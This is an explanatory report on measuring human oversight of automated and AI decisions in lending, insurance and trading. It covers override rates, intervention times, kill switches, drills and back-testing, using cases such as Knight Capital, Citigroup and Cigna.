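In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the published version of the study, Berg and colleagues find that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. They conclude that banks must either remove skewed incentives or have robust procedures to detect misreported data.

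This was one bank during a financial crisis, and its rating software was simple by current standards. But the method works wherever the person who checks an AI also supplies its inputs. For example, a claims handler could keep rewording a description of storm damage until a model proposes payment. To catch this, a firm can store every scoring attempt, count the cases that moved from fail to pass, and check which fields changed and how quickly. It should also require evidence for any change that reverses a recommendation.

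The OCC warned in 1997 that staff could treat applicants unequally by helping only some of them improve their qualifications before scoring. Even a complete log of scoring attempts would not show this help, because it comes before the first attempt.

### Calculating the rates

The OCC's 1997 definitions divide each kind of override by the number of applicants on the same side of the cut-off. For the invented lender, whose model recommended 7,000 approvals and 3,000 declines:

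- Low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below it = 150 ÷ 3,000 = 5%
- High-side override rate = declines at or above the cut-off ÷ all applicants at or above it = 140 ÷ 7,000 = 2%
- Overall override rate = all overrides ÷ all reviewed recommendations = 290 ÷ 10,000 = 2.9%

The overall rate does not show that reviewers were two and a half times as likely to reverse a decline as an approval. A much stricter team that approved 30 of the low scorers and declined 260 of the high scorers would also have an overall rate of 2.9%, but its low-side rate would be 1% and its high-side rate 3.7%.

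The overall rate can also change when reviewers behave exactly as before. If weaker applicants came the following month and the model recommended 5,000 approvals and 5,000 declines, the same 5% and 2% rates would produce 350 overrides. The overall rate would rise to 3.5%, and a manager might look for a change in the team's behaviour that had not happened.

The override rate can also depend on which applicants the lender counts in the denominator. Reviewers at the invented lender look at every application, so dividing by all applicants or only by those a person reviewed gives the same rate. Suppose instead that the lender approved 6,000 of the high scorers automatically and its reviewers declined 140 of the other 1,000. The high-side rate would then be 2% of all high scorers but 14% of those a person reviewed. The lower figure describes how much people alter the lending process as a whole,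 while the higher one describes how reviewers behave.

Many lenders that sent a band of middling scores to an analyst left those cases out of their override figures, which the OCC considered inappropriate. For a band from 190 to 210, it wanted banks to use 210 as the cut-off for override analysis, so that an approval inside the band would count as a low-side override. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants below 190 and 500 inside the band, and its analysts approve 50 of the first group and 300 of the second. Leaving out the band gives a low-side override rate of 5%, while the OCC's method gives 23% (350 ÷ 1,500).

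The OCC's reason was that decisions on marginal applicants help show how well the scorecard assesses them. When the model proposes no outcome for cases inside the band, reporting them separately preserves this information without inflating the override rate.

### Breaking the rates down

An average override rate can hide a reviewer who overrides far more often than the rest. If ten reviewers handle 1,000 of the lender's applications each, and nine of them override 10 times while the tenth overrides 200 times, the overall rate is 2.9%. The tenth reviewer may be reckless or may be the only one reading the files.

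Small differences between reviewers mean much less. If all reviewers had the same underlying rate of 2.9%, one with 1,000 randomly assigned cases would usually make between 19 and 39 overrides, and one with 100 cases would have about a one in twenty chance of making none. Random assignment matters because a senior underwriter who gets the difficult files will probably override more often than a trainee who gets the easy ones.

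Separating overrides by reason can change the measured rate just as much. If 90 of the lender's 150 low-side overrides applied a standing policy, such as approving existing customers with large deposits, only 60 reflected a reviewer's own judgement. Counting only those 60 lowers the low-side rate from 5% to 2%. A reason that keeps recurring may also point to something missing from the model. The OCC wanted banks to monitor override levels closely partly to find such gaps, and to phase out overrides that they could not show to be effective.

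Monthly figures may hide a sudden change. For example, the lender's reviewers might have overridden 60 of the first 5,000 cases and 230 of the next 5,000, after a model update. The rate would have risen from 1.2% to 4.6%, which is a good reason to examine the update. The year-end pattern at the European bank is a reason to check bonus and target dates as well.

Firms should also compare applicants from different groups who have similar scores. The OCC's examiners could compare applicants a bank approved by override with applicants from legally protected groups whom it refused at about the same score, and check whether the refused applicants were equally well qualified. A bank can make this comparison itself, but it needs more than the override rate, because the applicants it refused may never have had an override.

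If a firm divides its override data too finely, most differences between the groups will be due to chance. Ten reviewers, three reasons and four weeks make 120 groups, with an average of only 2.4 overrides in each.

### Setting an expected rate

The OCC told banks to set their own maximum override rate and noted that the manual for a purchased model usually prescribes a reasonable level. It accepted that the right level depends on the product, on whether the model assists a human decision or largely makes it, and on how far the bank has moved towards automation. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline repeats a rumour that OCC examiners used a 10% guideline, but adds that the guideline did not appear in their written procedures. A fixed 10% would be a strange standard, since it would allow the same override rate for an excellent model as for a poor one.

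Tasche proposes a limit that depends on the quality of the model. He treats an override as a correction. If experts could identify every wrong rating and changed only those, the override rate would equal the model's error rate. But nobody can identify a wrong rating with certainty from one case, because a company with an excellent rating may default through bad luck and a weak company may survive.

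Tasche therefore reduces the model's many grades to two groups, "safe" and "risky", and counts how often they fail to match what happens to borrowers. A grade belongs in the risky group if it is more common among borrowers who default than among those who survive. This rule minimises the expected cost of mistakes if missing a defaulter costs more, relative to wrongly treating a sound borrower as risky, as defaults become rarer. At a default rate of 1%, it would cost 99 times as much. He argues that this is roughly right for loans, where a lender risks losing much of the principal to earn a small margin.

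The natural error rate is the share of borrowers who end up in the wrong group:

Natural error rate = (default rate × share of defaulters rated safe) + (survival rate × share of survivors rated risky)

It depends on how well the model separates good borrowers from bad ones, which Tasche measures with the accuracy ratio. For a randomly chosen pair of borrowers, one who later defaults and one who doesn't, the ratio is the probability that the defaulter has the worse score minus the probability that the other borrower does. It is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one.

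If the scores of both groups follow bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, a short formula connects the two measures:

Natural error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹((AR + 1) ÷ 2) ÷ √2)

AR is the accuracy ratio, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an accuracy ratio of 0.8, (0.8 + 1) ÷ 2 is 0.9, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Dividing by √2 gives 0.906, and Φ(−0.906) is 18.2%.

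Real ratings come in separate grades and need not follow a bell curve, so Tasche also calculated the rate for an invented 17-grade model.

| Accuracy ratio | Bell-curve formula | 17 grades, 1% default rate | 17 grades, 10% default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 35.5% | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| 0.6 | 27.6% | 31.7% | 27.6% |
| 0.8 | 18.2% | 20.4% | 15.4% |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 11.8% | 13.1% |

The results are close enough for a rule of thumb. The figures for the graded model jump because a whole grade can switch between the safe and risky groups. At the start of the year, a bank can calculate its own natural error rate from the number of borrowers in each grade and the model's estimated default probabilities. This is useful for loans to large companies or banks, where there may be too few defaults to test the model directly.

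Tasche assumes that the model's default probabilities are correct on average, so overrides aren't needed to fix a general bias. He also assumes that experts leave minor disagreements alone and override only when a safe borrower looks risky or the reverse. Even then, he treats the natural error rate as an upper limit, because experts can't recognise most of the misclassified borrowers in advance.

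If the override rate exceeds the limit, either experts are changing correct ratings or the model is weaker than the bank thought. Tasche recommends checking the model's default estimates against actual defaults or, if there are too few, interviewing the experts about their overrides. A rate below the limit is ambiguous, so he suggests that internal audit check that staff followed the override procedure. The direction of overrides also matters, since a large majority of upgrades may mean that the model overestimates risk.

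Tasche's limit is very loose. For example, if 1% of 10,000 companies default and the model has an accuracy ratio of 0.8, it rates about 18 of the 100 defaulters safe and about 1,800 of the 9,900 survivors risky. That is an "error" rate of about 18%, and almost all of the errors are companies rated risky that didn't default. But about 96% of companies in the risky group survive, so a company's survival is little evidence that its rating was wrong. A bank that allowed an 18% override rate could be letting its experts change many sound ratings. The limit is better suited to spotting extreme overriding than to deciding what rate is normal.

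### Why equal rates can have opposite effects

A firm can get a more useful expectation by treating reviewers' good and bad changes separately. If each recommendation is simply right or wrong, the override rate R is:

R = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the AI's error rate, s is the detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers change), and f is the share of right recommendations that they change. The rate of helpful overrides is e·s, and the rate of harmful ones is (1 − e)·f.

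Two teams each review 10,000 recommendations from an AI that is wrong 4% of the time. Team A has a detection rate of 50% and changes 1% of the correct recommendations. Team B has a detection rate of 10% and changes 2.67% of the correct ones.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations before review | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 200 | 40 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 96 | 256 |
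| Total overrides | 296 | 296 |
| Override rate | 2.96% | 2.96% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 296 | 616 |

Team A removes about a quarter of the errors, while Team B increases them by more than half. (Team A has 296 overrides and 296 remaining errors by coincidence.) A manager who saw only the override rates would think the teams were equally good. Under these assumptions, reviewers reduce the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are right. About 68% of Team A's overrides are right, compared with 14% of Team B's.

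The formula gives every error the same weight, though approving a bad loan may cost far more than refusing a good one. It also works only if changing a wrong recommendation makes it right. This is true when the only options are to approve or decline, but a claims handler who changes a wrong payment of £2,000 to £3,000 may still be wrong.

The override rate puts bounds on what reviewers can have achieved. With 400 errors and 296 overrides, the final number of errors must lie between 104, if every override was right, and 696, if every override was wrong. A team with an override rate of 0.3% could have corrected at most 30 of the 400 errors, or 7.5%, however skilled it was.

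A firm can therefore set a minimum override rate as well as a maximum. If an AI is wrong 4% of the time and the firm wants reviewers to catch at least half of its errors, they must override at least 2% of its recommendations. If the firm also tolerates wrong changes to 1% of the right recommendations, it should expect an override rate of up to about 3% when reviewers catch half the errors. Better reviewers could catch more errors and push the rate higher, so a higher rate is a reason to examine the overrides rather than forbid them.

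To use the formula, the firm needs an up-to-date estimate of e from outside the review process, perhaps from known outcomes or seeded cases, whose right answers it already knows. If the AI's error rate doubled to 8% and Team A performed as well as before, its override rate should rise to about 4.9%. If the override rate stayed at 2.96% and the team still wrongly changed 1% of the right recommendations, it would be catching only about a quarter of the errors, although its monthly report would show no change.

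## Measuring how fast people intervene

An override rate shows how often people step in, but not whether they do so in time. For systems that act before anyone reviews the case, such as trading algorithms and payment agents, intervention time, counted from the start of the fault, is more useful.

### The four stages of intervention time

A firm can't work out what to fix from the total response time alone, because delays at different points have different causes. Suppose a faulty AI agent starts sending 30 wrong payments a minute.

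| Stage | Ends when | Minutes | With faster attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault to alert | The monitoring system raises an alert | 2 | 2 |
| Alert to human attention | A person opens the alert | 6 | 1 |
| Attention to decision | That person decides to stop the agent | 4 | 4 |
| Decision to effect | The last wrong payment leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 13 | 8 |
| Wrong payments sent | | 390 | 240 |

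Nearly half of the 13 minutes passes while the alert sits unread. Cutting that stage to one minute would save 150 payments, while halving the time to the alert would save only 30. The firm would gain more from better staffing, or from fewer false alarms to check, than from faster monitoring software.

The start of the fault is usually the hardest time to establish, since the first wrong payment may only come to light in a later investigation. The system logs the alert automatically, but timing from the alert leaves out the delay before it. This firm would then report 11 minutes even if the alert had come an hour after the fault began. The end time also needs care, because payments already in a queue may go out after someone presses the button.

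### Typical cases, slow cases and the reversal window

Suppose the firm has ten such faults in a year and stops them after 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 95 minutes. The mean is 15.2 minutes, which isn't close to any of them. The median of 6.5 minutes describes an ordinary incident fairly well, but the slowest incident accounted for 2,850 of the year's 4,560 wrong payments. The firm needs to report both the median and the slowest time. With so few incidents, it can list them all, including faults that ended by themselves before a person noticed, because these are the worst failures of attention.

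Whether 6.5 minutes is fast enough depends on the reversal window, the time the firm has to undo what the AI system did. If the firm can recall each payment for ten minutes after sending it, and recalls all it can when it stops the agent, stopping it after 13 minutes loses the 90 payments sent in the first three minutes and recovers the other 300. Stopping it after 8 minutes recovers all 240.

If each payment is final within seconds, stopping the agent limits further harm but recovers almost nothing. The faster team still loses all 240 payments, and even a team that reacted instantly would lose the 60 sent before the alert. The firm would do better to hold payments before they leave, or to cap how many the agent can send without approval. A cap of 50 would stop this agent in under two minutes, even if nobody was monitoring it.

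Other products leave more time to intervene. A lender may have days between approving a loan and paying it out. An insurer can reverse its refusal of a claim months later, but that doesn't help a patient who went without treatment in the meantime.

### The numbers in the trading rules

Trading has the most specific rules on speed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires them to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Kill functionality does not affect completed trades, which usually can no longer be reversed.

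Under Article 16, both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor the trading. Monitoring systems must generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. This limit covers only the first stage of intervention, the time until the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", and the firm needs a process for acting "as soon as possible" after an alert. If alerts arrived in four seconds but staff opened them after 40 minutes, the firm would meet the article's only time limit, though probably not its requirement for a timely response.

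Article 15 makes firms less dependent on how fast people intervene. After a set number of repeated executions of a strategy, the trading system must shut off automatically until a designated person turns it back on. If that person is slow, the firm misses some trading instead of adding to its losses.

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a briefing for national supervisors on algorithmic trading. It covers testing, governance, outsourcing and pre-trade controls, with some discussion of AI, and is non-binding, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Another law firm, Linklaters, warns that many small changes to an algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Such changes can also make measurements of intervention time out of date, because a team that could stop last year's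 version in five minutes may not recognise a fault in this year's.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had no formal procedure for investigating alerts about possible market abuse, and their alerts often took longer to close. At some firms, a few people handled a large volume of alerts. The FCA didn't publish figures for how quickly any of the ten firms could stop a faulty algorithm.

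### Knight Capital, 2012

The best public evidence on intervention time comes from enforcement cases, where investigators have reconstructed the events. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty order router and lost more than $460 million. The router was conventional software, not AI. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

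In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated that function. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for the customer. But in 2005, Knight had moved the counter that tracked those shares without retesting the function.

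At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff error messages that named the old function. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading started, the eighth server responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of its own. Knight made 4 million trades and built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or nearly $150 million for each minute the fault lasted.

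Knight took about 45 minutes to intervene after the first wrong trade, and more than two hours after the first e-mail. That e-mail came 89 minutes before the market opened, so Knight could have fixed the fault before then. Both figures seem worth recording, because the shorter one measures how well staff limited the damage and the longer one includes the time after the warning they missed.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened, so slow attention doesn't explain the 45 minutes. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limits and fell behind when volumes were high. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders.

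Knight also had no procedure to guide staff through a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began making the same error. If Knight had measured intervention time only up to the first human action, it might have recorded a fast intervention that made things worse.

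### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London broker-dealer took about 14 minutes to cancel a mistaken order in May 2022, and most of that delay came before anyone noticed the mistake. A trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Although a person made the original mistake, once a trading algorithm had started to carry out the order, people had to notice and stop it, just as they would with a faulty AI system. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) give the times.

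| Time on 2 May 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, and the trader overrides all those that allow it |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts to process the orders |
| 08:56:46 | The system has issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders |
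| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position in a risk system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk, gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

The pop-up showed only the first 18 of the 711 warnings unless the trader scrolled down. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and these stopped $248 billion of the basket. The trader overrode the rest without scrolling, then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The algorithm was running by 08:56:40, so the trader must have dealt with both pop-ups in about 40 seconds at most. Reading all 711 warnings at one per second would have taken nearly 12 minutes.

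The screen was also misleading. A price feed had failed, so the software multiplied 58 million units by −1 instead of by the index price. The only value the trader checked therefore read minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. The warning that the system couldn't find the basket's total value was visible only by scrolling to the bottom of the list.

Further automatic controls blocked or suspended most of the remaining orders. The algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

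The first alerts came within seconds of the algorithm starting. The trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem, roughly three quarters of the total time, and deciding what to do and carrying it out took about another three and a half. The alerts didn't prompt the trader to notice. The trader had opened the risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked a client's trade correctly. Meanwhile, according to the FCA, the covering desk was phoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market had fallen. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

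A firm should record what drew the person's attention as well as the 14 minutes, because the time alone doesn't show how lucky the firm was. Without the trader's unrelated check, the first escalation would have come at 09:31 and gone to a desk that didn't answer.

The same broker-dealer had lost $2.7 million in May 2018 partly because its monitoring system didn't rank alerts by size or urgency. A client wanted to move a large shareholding, which required a purchase and a matching sale in a closing auction. The exchange rejected both orders for being too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the alert about the sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning. When an error can be reversed only until a fixed time, as here, a firm learns more from how many minutes remained when someone opened the alert than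 from its average response time.

Eleven days after the 2022 incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a block that cancels any basket worth more than $4 billion. Its New York desk had had a similar block since 2013.

### When a review is too fast

Shorter intervention times are usually better, but a very short review time is a warning sign, because someone who decides a case faster than anyone could read it probably didn't review it.

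The best-known example is from American health insurance. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software first picked out claims where the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors then signed off the refusals. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took 10 seconds to submit 50 refusals.

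Cigna disputed this account as biased and incomplete. It said the process, known as PxDx, used simple sorting technology rather than AI to match billing codes, covered common and fairly inexpensive procedures, and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the process did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. This may be a reasonable defence of automating simple claims, but it doesn't show that a doctor exercised any judgement in 1.2 seconds.

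In July 2023, members of Cigna health plans filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage the court was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, could support a case.

An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is hard to interpret when doctors sign claims in batches. A doctor who spent eight minutes on one claim and signed another 399 without reading them would have the same average. A firm therefore needs to log whether the reviewer opened each file and how many cases they submitted with one click.

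A lender could time careful reviewers on typical files to set a plausible minimum review time, then report the share of decisions made faster than that. If nobody can read a certain kind of loan file in under 90 seconds, a reviewer who decides 80 of 100 such files in 10 seconds each is not reading most of them. The reviewer's average could still seem acceptable, since spending 10 minutes on each of the other 20 files would bring it to just over two minutes. Review time should also rise with the length and difficulty of the file, so a reviewer who spends the same time on every file is worth checking.

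Reviewers who know about a minimum review time can meet it by leaving the file open while they do something else, so a long review is only weak evidence of care. A very short review is fairly strong evidence that something went wrong, but less so when the reviewer has little to read, such as a single payment to a known account.

### Using drills to measure speed

Many firms will have too few serious faults to calculate a meaningful median. They can get more measurements by running drills, in which they simulate a fault and time each stage of the response. For the payment agent, the firm could run a copy that sends dummy payments and feed its activity into the normal monitoring system without warning the staff on duty. It would then record when the alert appears, when someone opens it, when they decide to act and when the last dummy payment leaves.

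European Commission trading rules already require firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, and these arrangements must include a policy for using the kill functionality. Firms must also test periodically that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

The timing of a drill matters. Citigroup's pop-up appeared on a bank holiday, eight minutes after a handover to a desk that didn't normally watch such orders. A drill on an ordinary morning with the usual team would have revealed little about how that desk would cope. Drills held at random across all the hours the system runs would eventually fall on holidays and handovers, though a firm may want to schedule some for those times.

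A drill should also cover every stage from the fault until the intervention takes effect. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time, which could not show what happened when an order passed through several of them. Similarly, a drill that begins with a phone call to the person in charge skips the first two stages, including the one that took longest at Citigroup.

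If staff meet the target in all 12 monthly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take about 60 successful drills in a row. People also probably intervene faster in drills than they would in practice, because stopping a dummy agent loses no business, while someone who stops a real one may have to justify the loss.

Drills can cause faults. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data, and it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks was still using that data to generate live prices on Monday morning.

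### When the kill switch does the damage

A kill switch that stops a faulty AI system may also stop legitimate business. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some asked whether a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example if shutting off one system also impeded payments across the financial system.

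If the faulty agent shares a gateway with 2,000 legitimate payments a minute, closing the gateway for 20 minutes would stop the wrong payments but also hold up 40,000 legitimate ones. Switching off only the agent would avoid this, provided the firm can tell which payments are the agent's. Trading firms must already be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, and to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. A drill can test whether the firm can switch off only the agent, how many legitimate transactions this blocks and how long the firm takes to restore normal service.

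Fear of side effects can also lengthen the decision stage. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". They recommend preparing and testing a fallback in advance, such as manual processing or simpler rules. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. In the company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared.

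AI agents could leave people less time to weigh these costs. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic".

Breeden worries that many trading agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and worsen a market fall. One firm's intervention time could then be a poor guide to safety, because its own agent might be working as designed, with no fault for staff to detect. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading. The Bank is experimenting with simulations, with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International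 Settlements, to find out which features of an agent's design could cause this herding. Simulations might also help estimate how quickly a market-wide stop would have to take effect, which no firm could learn from its own incident log.

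## Testing overrides against known outcomes

Overrides are easiest to back-test when the firm can see how each case turned out, as it can for low-side overrides and most changes to company ratings. High-side overrides need other methods.

The order of the work matters, because a team that already knows the results can pick the test that flatters its overrides:

1. Fix the outcome and the waiting period before any results arrive.
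2. Choose the benchmark that the overrides have to beat.
3. Group the cases by the model's score.
4. Compare each group with the benchmark.
5. Work out how much of the difference could be chance.
6. Break the results down by reason and by reviewer.

### Choosing the outcome and the benchmark

A back-test needs a precise definition of "default". The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, gives one that would suit in its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019). A borrower who defaults twice within the one-year window counts once, and a borrower whom the bank moves to a different model during the year still counts. A missed payment caused by a data error or a payment-system failure does not count as a default, but a bank can't use that exception to excuse a bad credit decision.

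The test also needs to track every loan for the same length of time. If a lender checks all its loans on 31 December, those from January have had about 11 months to default and those from November about one. Mixing them makes the overrides look safer than they are, especially if reviewers have recently been approving more. A longer waiting period catches more defaults, but the lender may have replaced the model before the results are in.

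The benchmark depends on what the firm wants to know. A lender can check whether reviewers spotted good borrowers whom the model had underrated by comparing the default rate on the overridden loans with the rate the model predicted for those borrowers. To find out whether the overrides made money, it should compare the default rate with the break-even rate, at which losses on defaults equal earnings on repaid loans, because the loans can default less often than the model predicted and still lose money.

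The model's prediction is a poor benchmark if the model overestimates or underestimates risk for all borrowers. The lender can check for this using loans that reviewers approved on the model's recommendation. Suppose the model predicted that 6% of these borrowers just above the cut-off would default, and only 4% did. Either the model was too pessimistic or the year was unusually good. If the same applies below the cut-off, the lender should adjust a prediction of 12% to 8%, and reviewers would have shown no skill if 8% of the loans they approved by override defaulted.

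For company ratings, the natural benchmarks are the probabilities of default before and after the override. One bank told the EBA that an actual default rate between the two for upgraded companies was a distortion, and proposed correcting for it once there was a long enough default history.

Ratings from outside agencies offer another comparison when defaults are rare. The EBA's *Consultation paper on the supervisory handbook* (2022) recommends using them to look for weaknesses in a bank's own model, but not as an objective benchmark. An analyst who disagrees with an agency may know the company better.

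### One month of low-side overrides, a year later

Suppose the invented lender's 150 low-side overrides were all for one-year loans, so it knows every outcome after 12 months. The model had predicted that 18 of these borrowers (12%) would default, and 12 (8%) did.

The reviewers therefore seem to have picked better borrowers than the model expected. But each repaid loan earns the lender $750 and each default costs it $10,000:

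Result = (138 × $750) − (12 × $10,000) = $103,500 − $120,000 = −$16,500

If the lender had followed the model, it would have declined all 150 applicants and been $16,500 better off. The break-even rate shows why:

Break-even default rate = 750 ÷ (750 + 10,000) ≈ 7%

Tasche uses the same fraction to decide when a bank should treat a borrower as risky. The fraction is the cost of turning away a good borrower divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of lending to a defaulter. The result is sensitive to the lender's inputs. If the lender had recovered another $2,000 from each defaulter, the break-even rate would have risen to 8.6% and the same 150 overrides would have made $7,500.

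Grouping the overrides by score shows where the money went.

| Points below the cut-off | Overrides | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 90 | 7.2 (8%) | 4 (4.4%) | +$24,500 |
| 21 to 40 | 40 | 6.0 (15%) | 4 (10%) | −$13,000 |
| More than 40 | 20 | 4.8 (24%) | 4 (20%) | −$28,000 |
| Total | 150 | 18.0 (12%) | 12 (8%) | −$16,500 |

The overrides close to the cut-off were profitable, and the 20 furthest from it lost more than the month's overall deficit. Grouping overrides by distance from the cut-off also makes months comparable. If a larger share of next month's overrides were far below the cut-off, the overall default rate would probably rise even if reviewers judged each group of applicants as well as before.

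### How much of this is chance?

The 8% is only an estimate of how risky these borrowers were. Another 150 people with exactly the same risk could easily have produced 8 defaults or 17. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying default rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small groups:

Interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

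Here p is the observed default rate, n is the number of loans, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 defaults in 150 loans, the Wilson interval runs from about 4.6% to 13.5%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when there are very few defaults. For 20 loans with no defaults, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that such borrowers are certain never to default. The Wilson interval gives 0% to 16%.

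The lender's interval contains both the 7% break-even rate and the 12% prediction, so the true rate could be above or below either one. The reviewers may have skill, or the model's forecast may have been right and the reviewers lucky. The lender lost $16,500 this month, but similar overrides may still be profitable in the long run.

The result is clearest for the smallest group, the 20 overrides more than 40 points below the cut-off. Their interval is about 8% to 42%, which lies just above break-even. The interval for the 90 overrides nearest the cut-off is about 2% to 11%, so their profit could be luck. The lender has some reason to restrict the most extreme overrides now, but much less reason to draw conclusions about the others.

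The formula for these intervals treats defaults as independent. If several borrowers work at the same factory and it closes, they may all default together, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

A lender can work out in advance how many overrides it needs. Suppose it wants to tell a true default rate of 8% from the model's 12%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (a "power" of 80%):

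n = [1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)]² ÷ (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 470

At 150 overrides a month, the lender would collect 470 in a little over three months and then wait a year for the outcomes. With only one month's overrides, it would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting the difference. If it compared the overrides with another group of loans instead of a fixed prediction, it would need about 880 loans in each group, because chance affects both default rates.

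Telling 8% from the break-even rate of 7% is far harder and would take about 5,000 overrides, or nearly three years' worth. By then the lender will probably have changed its model, prices or reviewers. A firm can therefore often find out whether its reviewers have any skill long before it can tell whether that skill is profitable.

### The errors that reviewers accepted

A larger sample of overrides still would not show what the reviewers missed. Each review of an AI recommendation has one of four results:

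| | Reviewer changes it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation is wrong | Error corrected | Error missed |
| AI recommendation is right | Error introduced | Right decision kept |

Two useful measures follow from these:

- Override accuracy = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors introduced)
- Detection rate = errors corrected ÷ (errors corrected + errors missed)

Override accuracy uses only the cases that reviewers changed. The detection rate also depends on the errors among the cases they accepted, which a back-test of overrides leaves out.

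Suppose an insurer's northern and southern teams each review 2,000 claims that an AI has proposed to pay or refuse. A panel of senior handlers later judges every claim without seeing what the AI proposed or the reviewer decided. By the panel's judgement, the AI was wrong on 100 of each team's claims.

| | Northern team | Southern team |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 30 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 70 | 20 |
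| Errors introduced | 10 | 40 |
| Right decisions kept | 1,890 | 1,860 |
| Override accuracy | 75% | 67% |
| Detection rate | 30% | 80% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 80 | 60 |

The southern team left fewer customers with a wrong decision, but a back-test of overrides alone would favour the northern team, whose overrides were right more often. The southern reviewers intervened in doubtful cases and were sometimes wrong, while the northern reviewers intervened mainly when the error was obvious. If the insurer rewarded override accuracy, it would encourage the southern team to intervene less in doubtful cases and let more errors through.

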